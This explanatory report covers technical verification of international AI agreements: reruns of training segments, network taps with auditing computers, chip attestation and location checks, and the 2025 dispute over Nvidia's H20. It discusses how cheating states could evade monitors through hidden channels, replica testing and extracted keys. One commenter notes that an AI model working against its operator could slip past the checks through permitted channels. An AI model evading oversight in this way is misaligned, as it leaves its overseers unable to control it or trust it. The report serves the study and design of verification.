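Chips store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of operations affects the answer. A chip that keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A real chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. Donaghy and colleagues list other causes of differing results. For example, some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, and different makes of chip produce different random numbers from the same seed.

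Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences between a run and its rerun grow. Jia and colleagues measured this on small image classifiers by dividing the gap between a run and its rerun by the gap between two independently trained models. For one classifier, this ratio rose from 0.1 percent after one step to about 95 percent after the full 78,000 steps, even though the rerun used the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. The method therefore compares short segments instead of reproducing the final weights.

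A training log is easier to check if the verifier uses the same equipment as the developer. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking a model's answers rather than its training, says that suitable software can give identical results on a fixed type of chip, but that verifiers will probably need to allow some tolerance across different set-ups. Rivals may not have the same equipment. If a Chinese developer trained on Chinese chips and the verifier had only Nvidia's, the verifier could not easily tell differences caused by the hardware from signs of cheating. Shavit suggests a trusted cluster for each type of chip, so the developer's country would have to supply some of the hardware the other side relied on.

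Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

error = (distance between the rerun's final weights and the reported ones) ÷ (average distance that the two moved from the starting checkpoint).

If both moved about 10 units and ended 0.3 apart, the error is 3 percent. The verifier can rerun honest segments several times to see how much the results vary, and set the tolerance somewhat above that. Jia and colleagues suggest the law might set the acceptable range.

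Suppose honest errors are usually 2 to 3 percent, the agreed tolerance is 4 percent, and one segment has an error of 4.5 percent. The verifier suspects undeclared data, but the developer blames a faulty chip, which is plausible given how often chips failed in Meta's run. The verifier cannot tell from the size of the error alone which explanation is right.

The sampling formula also applies to false alarms, which makes the problem worse. If one honest segment in 100 exceeded the tolerance, an honest developer would fail at least one of 300 checks in about 95 percent of audits. Reducing that to 5 percent would require a tolerance loose enough that only about one honest segment in 6,000 exceeded it, but a looser tolerance gives a dishonest developer more room to cheat. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that nobody has shown "small enough" differences to be harmless when one party is trying to exploit them.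 An agreement would need a procedure for borderline results, such as a second rerun with checkpoints closer together, before either side could treat one as a violation.

### Forged proofs and the replies to them

Researchers have forged some proofs of this kind by producing false transcripts that passed the original checks. Shavit's verifier has an even harder task than Jia's did, because the developer being audited has the true transcript to work from and might be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training run cost.

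Choi and colleagues respond by not letting the developer freely choose the model's starting weights or the order of the data. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data, adds a random number and hashes the result. That final hash is the seed that determines both. Changing one item changes the seed, which changes the whole order. The developer therefore cannot easily work backwards from a finished model to a different dataset that would have produced it.

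They also found a test that takes less computation than retraining. A language model does unusually well on text it has just seen and then gradually forgets it. If a transcript is true, each checkpoint's advantage over its performance on unseen text should be largest on the data from the segment just before it. The verifier can test this on 1 percent of the data in every segment, using about 1.3 percent as much computation in total as the original training.

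The main experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. The tests detected transcripts that joined two separate runs or contained invented checkpoints. They also detected when a developer had skipped even a small part of the declared data. The pattern was clearer in a model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million, which is encouraging for use on larger models.

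Extra data was harder to find. The memory test could not detect it because the verifier did not know which text to try. When the researchers put the extra data into a single segment, the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the problem, even when they added only 5 percent computer code. But they accept that a modest amount spread over a few segments would escape detection. Their protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody can fix the order of data that does not yet exist. The protocol therefore leaves out much of a frontier model's later training.

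Shavit adds that the developer must commit to a transcript without knowing every test the verifier will apply, so the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Secret tests may deter a company from cheating, but they would be harder to arrange between states, because a developer would want to read any program that would handle its weights inside the trusted cluster.

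### What work in 2025 and 2026 has kept, changed and dropped

Later proposals keep the random spot-check. Baker and colleagues extend it from training to other AI computations, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that partial reruns in a trusted data centre could verify practically every property of a training run. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientific results, keeps the commitments and the tolerance but reduces the storage. At the end of each pass through the data, the researcher publishes one hash covering all the checkpoints from that pass, keeps the segments drawn for checking and deletes the rest. If a treaty used this method, a state that became suspicious a year later could not check a different sample, because the other segments would be gone.

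In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replay a random selection of steps. An improper change must either alter the fingerprint or affect so many weights that a replay is likely to expose it. On a model with 2 billion weights, this added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use. However, the fast version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot tamper with it. A state with skilled hackers could well be able to.

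Other researchers have tried to make the comparison harder to dispute. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation and narrows any dispute to a single operation, which the parties can then check separately. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, use no tolerance. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights using RepOps, a software library also described in *Verde* (2025), which forces every type of chip to add numbers in the same order. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the published result. *Hawkeye* instead uses ordinary processors to reproduce exactly the matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, that an Nvidia chip performed, and the trainer does not have to change its software.

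Exact replay would prevent most disputes over borderline results, and it may be the most useful advance on Shavit's design for two states that distrust each other. But the fixed order slows training somewhat, the developer has to adopt it before the run begins, and the Gensyn model has less than one six-hundredth as many weights as the trillion-weight example. Exact replay doesn't remove the limits of sampling either. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps until the whole run is covered, which is possible only because Donaghy and colleagues have published everything.

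A cryptographic proof that the training took place as recorded would avoid both sampling and reruns. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) contrasts such proofs with replaying checkpoints, which takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance. The proofs, however, take a long time to compute. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, proving a single step of the trillion-weight run would take about 28 hours, and the run has a million steps.

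Shavit's on-chip snapshots have made less progress. *SciCheck* and *OPEN-1B* both start from checkpoints that the developer saved, so they can show that a recorded computation leads to the recorded weights, but not which machines performed it or what else those machines did. The snapshots were supposed to link the computation to the machines. Without them, a verifier needs other evidence that does not come from the developer's files, such as a copy of the data passing between the machines.

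## Network taps and re-execution in data centres

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing along a cable between machines. Stock exchanges use taps to keep timestamped records of trading, and telecommunications companies use them for lawful wiretaps. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposes that rival governments use taps to check what each other's data centres are doing. Like Shavit's snapshots, a tap would supply evidence from outside the developer's files, but it would also work with chips that companies already own. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and invites criticism, which several readers gave in the comments on the online version.

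### From the cable to the verdict

Cankaya's draft follows a single request to a finished model. This work is called inference, as opposed to training. If the data centre were in China, the Chinese side would be the prover and an American agency would be the verifier. In an American data centre, they would swap roles.

A customer's question arrives over a fibre-optic cable, and a group of chips produces the answer, which leaves by the same cable. The tap copies everything on the cable, including files, engineers' commands and other customers' traffic. It divides the stream into short groups of packets (the small units in which networks carry data), computes a hash of each group, and sends only the hashes to the American agency. The Chinese operator has to keep the plaintext, meaning the data itself, or be able to reproduce it. The operator also writes a manifest, which might record that hashes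 5,001 to 5,040 cover the answer to a particular question.

These hashes serve as commitments, but the verifier's device computes them as the data passes, so the operator cannot wait to see how the work turned out before deciding what to record.

The operator needs to know that the American tap sends out only hashes, so an optical splitter divides the light leaving the tap and gives the operator an exact copy of what the agency receives. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the tap's. A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing or shape of the light pulses, so the operator's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light, and changes its timing before sending it on. A second splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the tap, which checks that the operator has not altered the hashes.

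Later, the agency picks some hashes at random and sends the list over a one-way link to an "auditing environment", a small group of computers inside the Chinese data centre that is connected to the outside only by a few controlled links. The operator loads the plaintext for those hashes and the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the weights, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together.

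The auditing environment contains at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. Each set checks that the plaintext produces the committed hash, reassembles the question and answer, runs the declared model on the question again, and compares the result with the recorded answer. It can then check whether the agreement allows that model and that use. A result leaves the building only if all the sets produce it. It might be only a list of the hashes checked or, if something is wrong, the hashes of the suspicious data.

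If the operator cannot produce the plaintext, or produces data with the wrong hash, it has failed the challenge. If the rerun gives a different answer from the recorded one, the operator may have used another model, or there may have been a technical fault. If the sets of computers produce different results, no result is released and investigators have to find out why.

A training run is harder to follow because most of its traffic never leaves the building. At every step, thousands of chips exchange corrections to the weights over internal networks, which carry far more data than the cables to the outside world. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya notes that taps can go on either kind of link. For training, the draft suggests either drawing the monitored boundary around the entire cluster or tapping the internal networks and probably copying only random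 portions of the traffic. If training data and checkpoints crossed a tap on their way in and out of storage, the auditing environment could rerun the segments between checkpoints, as Shavit proposed. Cankaya would probably start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until the methods for training are ready. The system in its present form would therefore reveal more about how a country uses its models than about how it trained them.

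### Reasons for the design

The tap's logic is built into its circuits, so it has no software for an attacker to change. It reads the labels that route a packet but does not interpret the contents. As a result, its hashes divide files at arbitrary points, and a hash alone does not show whether it covers a model's answer or a routine file transfer. The verifier needs the operator's manifest to choose useful samples but does not have to trust it, because the auditing computers check the manifest against the data.

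All the complicated work happens in the auditing environment, where programs can change. If the two governments adopt a new rule, they can write a new test without replacing any taps and apply it to old records. Anyone cheating would therefore have to guess what future tests will detect. A state that became suspicious later could also draw a fresh sample, which *SciCheck* would not allow. The operator has to store the records to make this possible.

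Each state relies on its own chips, and the two jointly inspect only simple optical parts, so the design does not require a chip that both governments trust. The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya thinks rival states have little hope of proving that a complex chip is free of hidden alterations. Researchers have made such alterations by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon during manufacture, without adding any components, and these are very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey which found that no single inspection technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

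A country's own trusted chips may be too slow to rerun a frontier model. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted device send the work to a fast commercial chip, withhold the result that the operator recorded, and compare the two results itself. A chip that had been tampered with could not simply copy the recorded result, because it would not have it. This eases a problem in Shavit's scheme, in which a state might have to trust a cluster of its rival's chips, but it works only if nobody can pass the recorded result to the chip some other way.

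Duplicate devices from different supply chains give further protection, because an attacker who had found a flaw in one product would need to defeat the others at the same moment and make them all produce the same false result. That is much easier if the products share software or a basic design, so Cankaya wants them to have as little in common as possible.

Guards are necessary because the taps are useless if data can leave by another route. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables, and everyone who enters, and sensors for unexpected radio signals or sound. Inspectors would check random samples of the equipment. He does not expect to stop every leak, but he thinks hidden channels can feasibly be kept below the range of kilobits per second. At 1,000 bits a second, the two-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier trillion-weight example would take about 500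 years to leave the building.

A short trade secret could leak much faster. The auditing environment therefore needs stricter protection than the rest of the site, since American devices there would handle Chinese weights and customer data. The environment might fill only three racks, which would make the stricter protection more practical.

Cankaya and colleagues have worked out the tap in more detail, as a "Secure Gateway Device" for the links between a data centre and the outside world. Besides hashing the traffic, it overwrites parts of each packet's label that an operator could use to carry hidden messages. The replacement values come from random numbers that the two sides generate together, so neither can choose them. The device is meant to stop the results of a secret computation from leaving the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the computation itself.

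Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the price of a rack-scale AI system at more than $3 million. For a $3 million system, monitoring would have to cost less than $300,000, and ideally less than $30,000. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months, which rules out waiting for new kinds of chips.

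It is still uncertain whether the system can meet that target. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively cheap parts. But according to the draft, Cankaya's estimate for taps on the outside links assumes that total traffic is at most 100 times the customer traffic, and the actual mix is an open question. One commenter warned that an expensive system would encourage companies to move serious work to unmonitored hardware.

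### Deterring a cheat who must stay hidden

Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government acting together with all its companies, has some of the best hackers in the world, and wants to break the rules in secret. The verifier is an equally capable rival alliance that wants to steal the prover's weights, code and data. The hashes go directly to the verifier, unlike the findings of a parallel audit.

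Security against such an opponent sounds almost impossible, because an attacker can usually keep trying until something works. But a state that secretly breaks a treaty wants to go on looking like a loyal member, so a single detected attempt could ruin the plan. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call this kind of opponent a covert adversary. Cheating does not pay such an opponent when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

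Suppose a government values a secret training run at 10 units and thinks that being caught would do it 30 units of harm. If one audit has a 20 percent chance of finding the run, the expected harm is 6 units, so cheating is worthwhile. With ten independent audits, the chance that at least one finds the run is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. The expected harm rises to about 27 units, which is more than the run is worth, so ten mediocre audits can deter cheating better than one fairly good audit.

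The calculation assumes that the audits are independent. Cankaya points out that a state could build a replica of the monitoring equipment. It could then practise on the replica until it found a reliable way to evade detection. If all ten audits had the same weakness, the chance of detection would be no higher after ten than after one. This is another reason to vary the devices and tests.

With monthly audits, a 100-day training run would face only three before it finished, and the chance of detection by then would be 49 percent. Later audits could still find evidence in the stored records, but the government would already have its model. If the model had given it a decisive advantage, the government might not care much about the penalty.

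Engineers can raise the chance of detection, but they have little influence over the gain from cheating or the penalty for being caught. A government that expected the next model to settle a military contest might think the gain worth almost any sanction. The penalty depends partly on whether the other government would act on the evidence, which it might not want to do during a trade negotiation.

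One commenter pointed out that the draft covers only cheating by humans. An AI model working against its own operator might do so through permitted channels, with traffic that passes the technical checks. Sanctions on its operator's country might not deter it.

### Fraud or fault

When a rerun does not match the record, the cause could be fraud, a stray particle that changed one bit in a chip's memory, or a mistake in the auditing software. A verifier that usually accepts "malfunction" as an explanation gives a cheat a ready excuse, but if it treats every mismatch as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as an example of what governments can do with ambiguous technical evidence.

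Even a very low error rate would create false alarms to investigate. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it screened one million, and one honest piece in 100,000 failed to match, an honest country would produce ten alarms every day, and one extra alarm caused by cheating would not stand out.

To narrow down the cause of a mismatch, investigators might first compare results from the three sets of auditing computers, since a fault in one set should leave the other two in agreement. If all three agreed but differed from the recorded answer, investigators could check more records from the same chips at around the same time. Those records would match if the cause was a single flipped bit, but an undeclared model would probably produce repeated mismatches. A cheat who caused only occasional mismatches would be harder to identify, but would probably get less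 forbidden work done.

Cankaya proposes that the two sides test the system before relying on it, to learn which false alarms are normal. He also proposes that they agree on a series of steps that disclose progressively more information until they can attribute a mismatch to error or malice. He does not say what those steps should be. They would be difficult to negotiate, because the final steps might require a government to show its rival the secrets that the system is supposed to protect.

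A dishonest verifier could also use faults to spy, by deliberately making its own auditing computer produce a mismatching output. The result would then stay inside, but its absence could still pass on one bit of information. So the two sides would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

The size of the problem depends on the rule. The draft treats checking a model against an approved list as a task that needs no judgement. Checking whether somebody used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, does need judgement, and Cankaya would give much of that work to AI programs called inspector agents. Two commenters objected that these agents would raise many false alarms. They argued that a cheat would not have to avoid the samples, because the verifier would get used to ignoring alarms. The objection seems sound, and it suggests that a first agreement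 should restrict which models a country may run before trying to restrict how they are used.

The commenters also disagreed with Cankaya about exact reruns. One thought that making every part of a company's software produce repeatable results would slow most real work. Cankaya replied that popular inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training.

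### Showing that a site does not train

An agreement might allow data centres to keep serving customers but ban them from training new frontier models. The operator would then have to prove that no such training had taken place. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* offers a way to do this without revealing confidential information. Its central idea is that inference, unlike a frontier training run, divides naturally into small, separate pieces of work.

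The operator commits to a fixed package containing the model's weights and the code that runs it. Every later output from the site must be reproducible from the package with small amounts of computation and new input.

A very long request of one million tokens takes up about two megabytes. The trillion-weight model uses roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP to read it, at two operations per weight for each token. The example training run used 16.7 trillion tokens and 10^26 FLOP. Reproducing its final checkpoint from the fixed package would take about 17 million times as much input as that request and 50 million times as much computation. The limits could be set a thousand times higher than any customer needs and still exclude the run by a wide margin.

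An operator could not meet the limits by dividing the training into smaller pieces, because each piece would have to start from the weights the previous piece produced. Those weights are not in the fixed package, so they would count as new input, and at two terabytes they are a million times larger than the long request.

To enforce the limits, the verifier would sample pairs of inputs and outputs from the tapped traffic. It would check that each pair was small enough, and that a computer could reproduce the output from the input within the permitted amount of computation. It would not need to see the weights or the code. The paper argues that no site could pass these tests while carrying out a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to pass them.

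If the operator could replace the fixed package often, for example by installing new weights every hour, it could use the replacements to carry a training run's progress from one hour to the next. An agreement would have to make replacements rare or limit them to models that both sides had already approved.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a site that did nothing but inference could still produce material for training elsewhere, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running a model on practice tasks. It adds that existing proposals would make this harder, for instance by limiting bandwidth, which would slow the delivery of updated models to the monitored site. A certificate of "inference only" is therefore most useful when the verifier is also fairly confident that there are no large undeclared sites.

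Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a system that limits network traffic rather than rerunning workloads. It divides the chips into small groups, called pods, and caps traffic in and out of each pod at a rate high enough for inference but too low for frontier training. It also assigns requests to pods at random, which makes it harder for several pods to cooperate on a hidden run.

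If the limit were 10 megabytes a second for each pod, for example, sending one full set of corrections for the trillion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, would take more than two days. In the example run, the chips exchanged corrections about every eight seconds. Training methods that communicate less often would narrow this gap, but how much they will improve is uncertain. Lucid's design avoids stored plaintext and disputes about inexact reruns, but it cannot show which model a site is running.

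Zero-knowledge proofs are Cankaya's "plan B" for replacing the auditing environment. Such a proof shows the verifier that a computation gave the stated result without revealing the private data behind it, so no American device would handle Chinese plaintext. The draft cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. That is slow, but the verifier needs proofs only for a random sample.

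Cankaya applies that speed to a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. If the operator set aside 100 chips, only 0.05 percent of the fleet, they could prove about 11,000 requests daily. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95 percent confidence, that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. But 0.028 percent of 17 billion is almost 5 million requests, which could be serious if the forbidden use were a large hacking campaign.

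Training is more demanding. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, address the problem because rules based on training compute still rely on companies' self-reporting. With a practical zero-knowledge method, neither country would need to put its machines in the other's data centres, which may be the part of Cankaya's system that security agencies would resist most.

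### Pilots and plans for a verifiable data centre

Two companies have begun building parts of these systems, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo's pilot combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It uses *DiFR*, which allows for small numerical differences, so the rerun does not have to match the original exactly.

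Amodo is also working on memory wipes. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, its memory has no room for anything else, such as a partly trained model. Cankaya estimates that a wipe would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its built-in drives.

Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement is sensible because a company that builds a safeguard has an interest in showing that it works.

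Amodo Design reports no results from either the pilot or the testbed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes measurements made with an H200 and electrical sensors that Amodo provided, but it covers one chip's power supply and does not test taps, auditing computers and reruns working together against an attacker.

Several basic parts are still missing. Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic the way he needs, although he considers the research problem mostly solved. Nobody has made a fixed-function version of the device that removes hidden messages, and the most advanced working example he knows of is a reprogrammed network switch. Amodo is still investigating whether optical splitters work reliably at the speeds of a data centre's internal networks. That matters particularly for training, which uses those networks most heavily.

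IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and that most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes. A 2026 IFP report responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body. The consortium would decide what the technology has to verify and by when, award grants, and obtain AI hardware for researchers to test and break. An ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, which few universities or non-profits could afford.

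The consortium would also run a contest in which each team received a small computing cluster and signed mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest could expose weaknesses in particular devices and give the first realistic figures for detection and false-alarm rates. Checking the deterrence condition requires the detection rate, and designing a sensible attribution procedure requires the false-alarm rate.

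IFP's largest project is a pilot data centre in which every part of a verification system works together at an acceptable cost. American intelligence agencies would help test the system by trying to defeat it. Their skills would make the test more demanding, but their involvement could worry China, because they would learn the system's weaknesses first and might keep some to themselves. Beijing would probably not rely on the result unless Chinese engineers had a copy of the system to attack or an equal part in the tests. IFP separately recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly.

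## Attestation by chips and the 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20

Taps and auditing computers sit outside the AI chip because rival states have little hope of proving that such a complex device contains no hidden alterations. With attestation, the chip itself signs a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. Some commercial AI chips can already do this, so attestation could be cheaper than fitting new devices to every cable. But anyone who relies on the statement has to trust the chip's maker, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator publicly questioned whether it could trust Nvidia.

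### How a chip signs a statement

A chip that can attest leaves the factory with its own secret key built into its circuits. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key, vouching that the holder of the secret key is a genuine chip of a certain model.

Each time the chip starts, a small piece of permanent code called the root of trust computes a hash of the firmware before running it. Engineers call this hash a measurement. The firmware can measure the next program in the same way, and the chip stores the results where later software cannot rewrite them.

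Suppose an American auditor wants to check a chip that appears in a Chinese training log. The auditor sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and measurements of its software. The number shows that the report was made after the auditor's request. The auditor then checks the signature against the chip's public key, the key against the maker's certificate, and the measurements against the maker's list of approved software. Nvidia's system follows this pattern. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, it uses the company's own root certificates, lists of expected values for particular firmware versions, and a remote checking service.

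If all 29,000 chips in the earlier example produced a report every hour for 100 days, the auditor would receive about 70 million reports. These would be good evidence for the job schedule, because they would show that 29,000 different, genuine chips were running approved firmware at those moments. But chips running the same firmware can train a language model or run a weather forecast. To tell which they were doing, the auditor would need the measured software to include a logging program that hashed every data batch and checkpoint and had the chip sign the results.

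A log made this way would be strong evidence of its origin. Its accuracy would depend on the logging program, and Baker and colleagues list part of that problem as unsolved, since a developer might disguise the training code or the location of the model and data even if the system software were verified. A measurement also describes a program only at the moment it loads, so it would not change if an attacker later exploited a flaw in the program. Chips that the developer leaves out of the log produce no reports, so attestation does little to show that a log is complete.

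### A yes-or-no answer

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor. The hardware protects its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change a program running inside it. Attestation lets outsiders check which program is running there.

Lucid Computing, the startup with the H100 testbed, is building software to run in these environments on AI chips. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* reports that the software can confirm whether a chip is running a particular model or training a model, and sends only a yes or a no. Lucid's chief executive, Kristian Rönn, says this protects trade secrets and users' privacy.

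In a check of this kind, both governments might first inspect the program and agree on its hash. The chip would then load the program into the protected environment and attest to the hash. The program would hash the weights in memory and compare the result with a list of approved models. It could hash them again an hour later to detect training, because weights change during training but not while a model answers questions. Finally, it would sign "yes" or "no".

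A dishonest program that gave one yes-or-no answer an hour could leak a 256-bit password in 11 days by encoding one bit in each answer, although a string of unexplained "no"s would attract attention. The operator therefore has to read the program before letting it run.

The verifier, by contrast, worries that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, which is why Shavit added physical inspections. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. Anyone with such a key can sign false reports that pass the auditor's checks. State laboratories could presumably develop stronger attacks.

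### American plans to locate exported chips

The American proposals that alarmed China concerned where chips go. Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping through third countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require some way of tracking exported chips. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended that the government explore using location checks.

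One popular method for locating a chip builds on attestation. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with its signed identity, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its reply in 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Under a treaty, the same test could help confirm that the chips in a training log are at a declared site.

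### The summons and Nvidia's denial

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers, with its performance reduced to meet American export limits. The US government began requiring a licence to export it in April 2025, and in mid-July Nvidia announced that it expected to receive licences and resume sales.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which led the drafting of the Interim Measures, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20 and to supply supporting documents. The regulator's notice cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and a claim by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The notice contained no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

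Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that the chips also have no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit a built-in off switch.

Nvidia's denial may well be true, but the company had no good way to prove it. Documents can show what designers meant to put in a chip, but they cannot rule out additions. Beijing also had a commercial reason to press the complaint, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

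In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license H20 sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and press reports later that month said that Nvidia had asked suppliers to stop work on it. The administration later allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. The article adds that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

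### The Chip Security Act

The industry strongly opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month by 42 votes to none, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In November Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the bill's requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

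On 3 December the bill's sponsors won the consent of the last congressional leader they needed to include it in the annual defence package. According to Eastland, this greatly improves the bill's chances, but Congress still has to pass the package.

The House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, had set out the bill's terms in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would give the Commerce Department a year to write a rule for AI chips sent abroad. The department could accept periodic inspections, attestations by a reliable company, or location signals. Attestation here means a company's statement that it still has the chips, rather than a chip's signed report. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and user. This record would resemble the register that Shavit's scheme needs, but it would belong to the United States and cover only chips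 abroad. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the work would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

The amendment states that nothing in it directs the department to require the features that worry China most: a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs changes to the hardware. A sceptical Chinese reader could object that the amendment does not forbid the department from requiring a kill switch. Later reviews would also examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips, and the department could then demand stronger mechanisms. The rules would not apply to chips in the United States.

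As a next step, Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. An operator whose licence lapsed would probably see little difference between this requirement and a remote off switch.

### From a voluntary tool to a condition of sale

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, described it as optional, run by the customer and unable to disable a chip. Its code is open for inspection. The software sends each chip's location, workload and power use to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. An auditor would want to compare several of those figures with a training log.

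On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds". TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will use it to verify chips' identities and locations when the US export bureau inspects. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement.

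A voluntary maintenance tool thus became a means of American inspection within a year, without anyone hiding anything in a chip. This makes the Chinese suspicion easier to understand, because a buyer can study what a monitoring function does today, but the supplier and its government may decide what it does next year. Even if the US government regards such a function as a check on smuggling, the Chinese government may see it as surveillance or a step towards a remote off switch. Free Times reports that the 2025 episode still feeds Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology.

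### The same doubt in Washington

The United States is equally suspicious of Chinese chips. From December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, or from others that the US government links to Beijing. The National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* explains that Congress feared "hardware backdoors, malicious firmware, and malicious software" that a manufacturer might add during production. The rule proposed in February 2026 would give contractors 72 hours to report any such chip they find or suspect in goods they have supplied.

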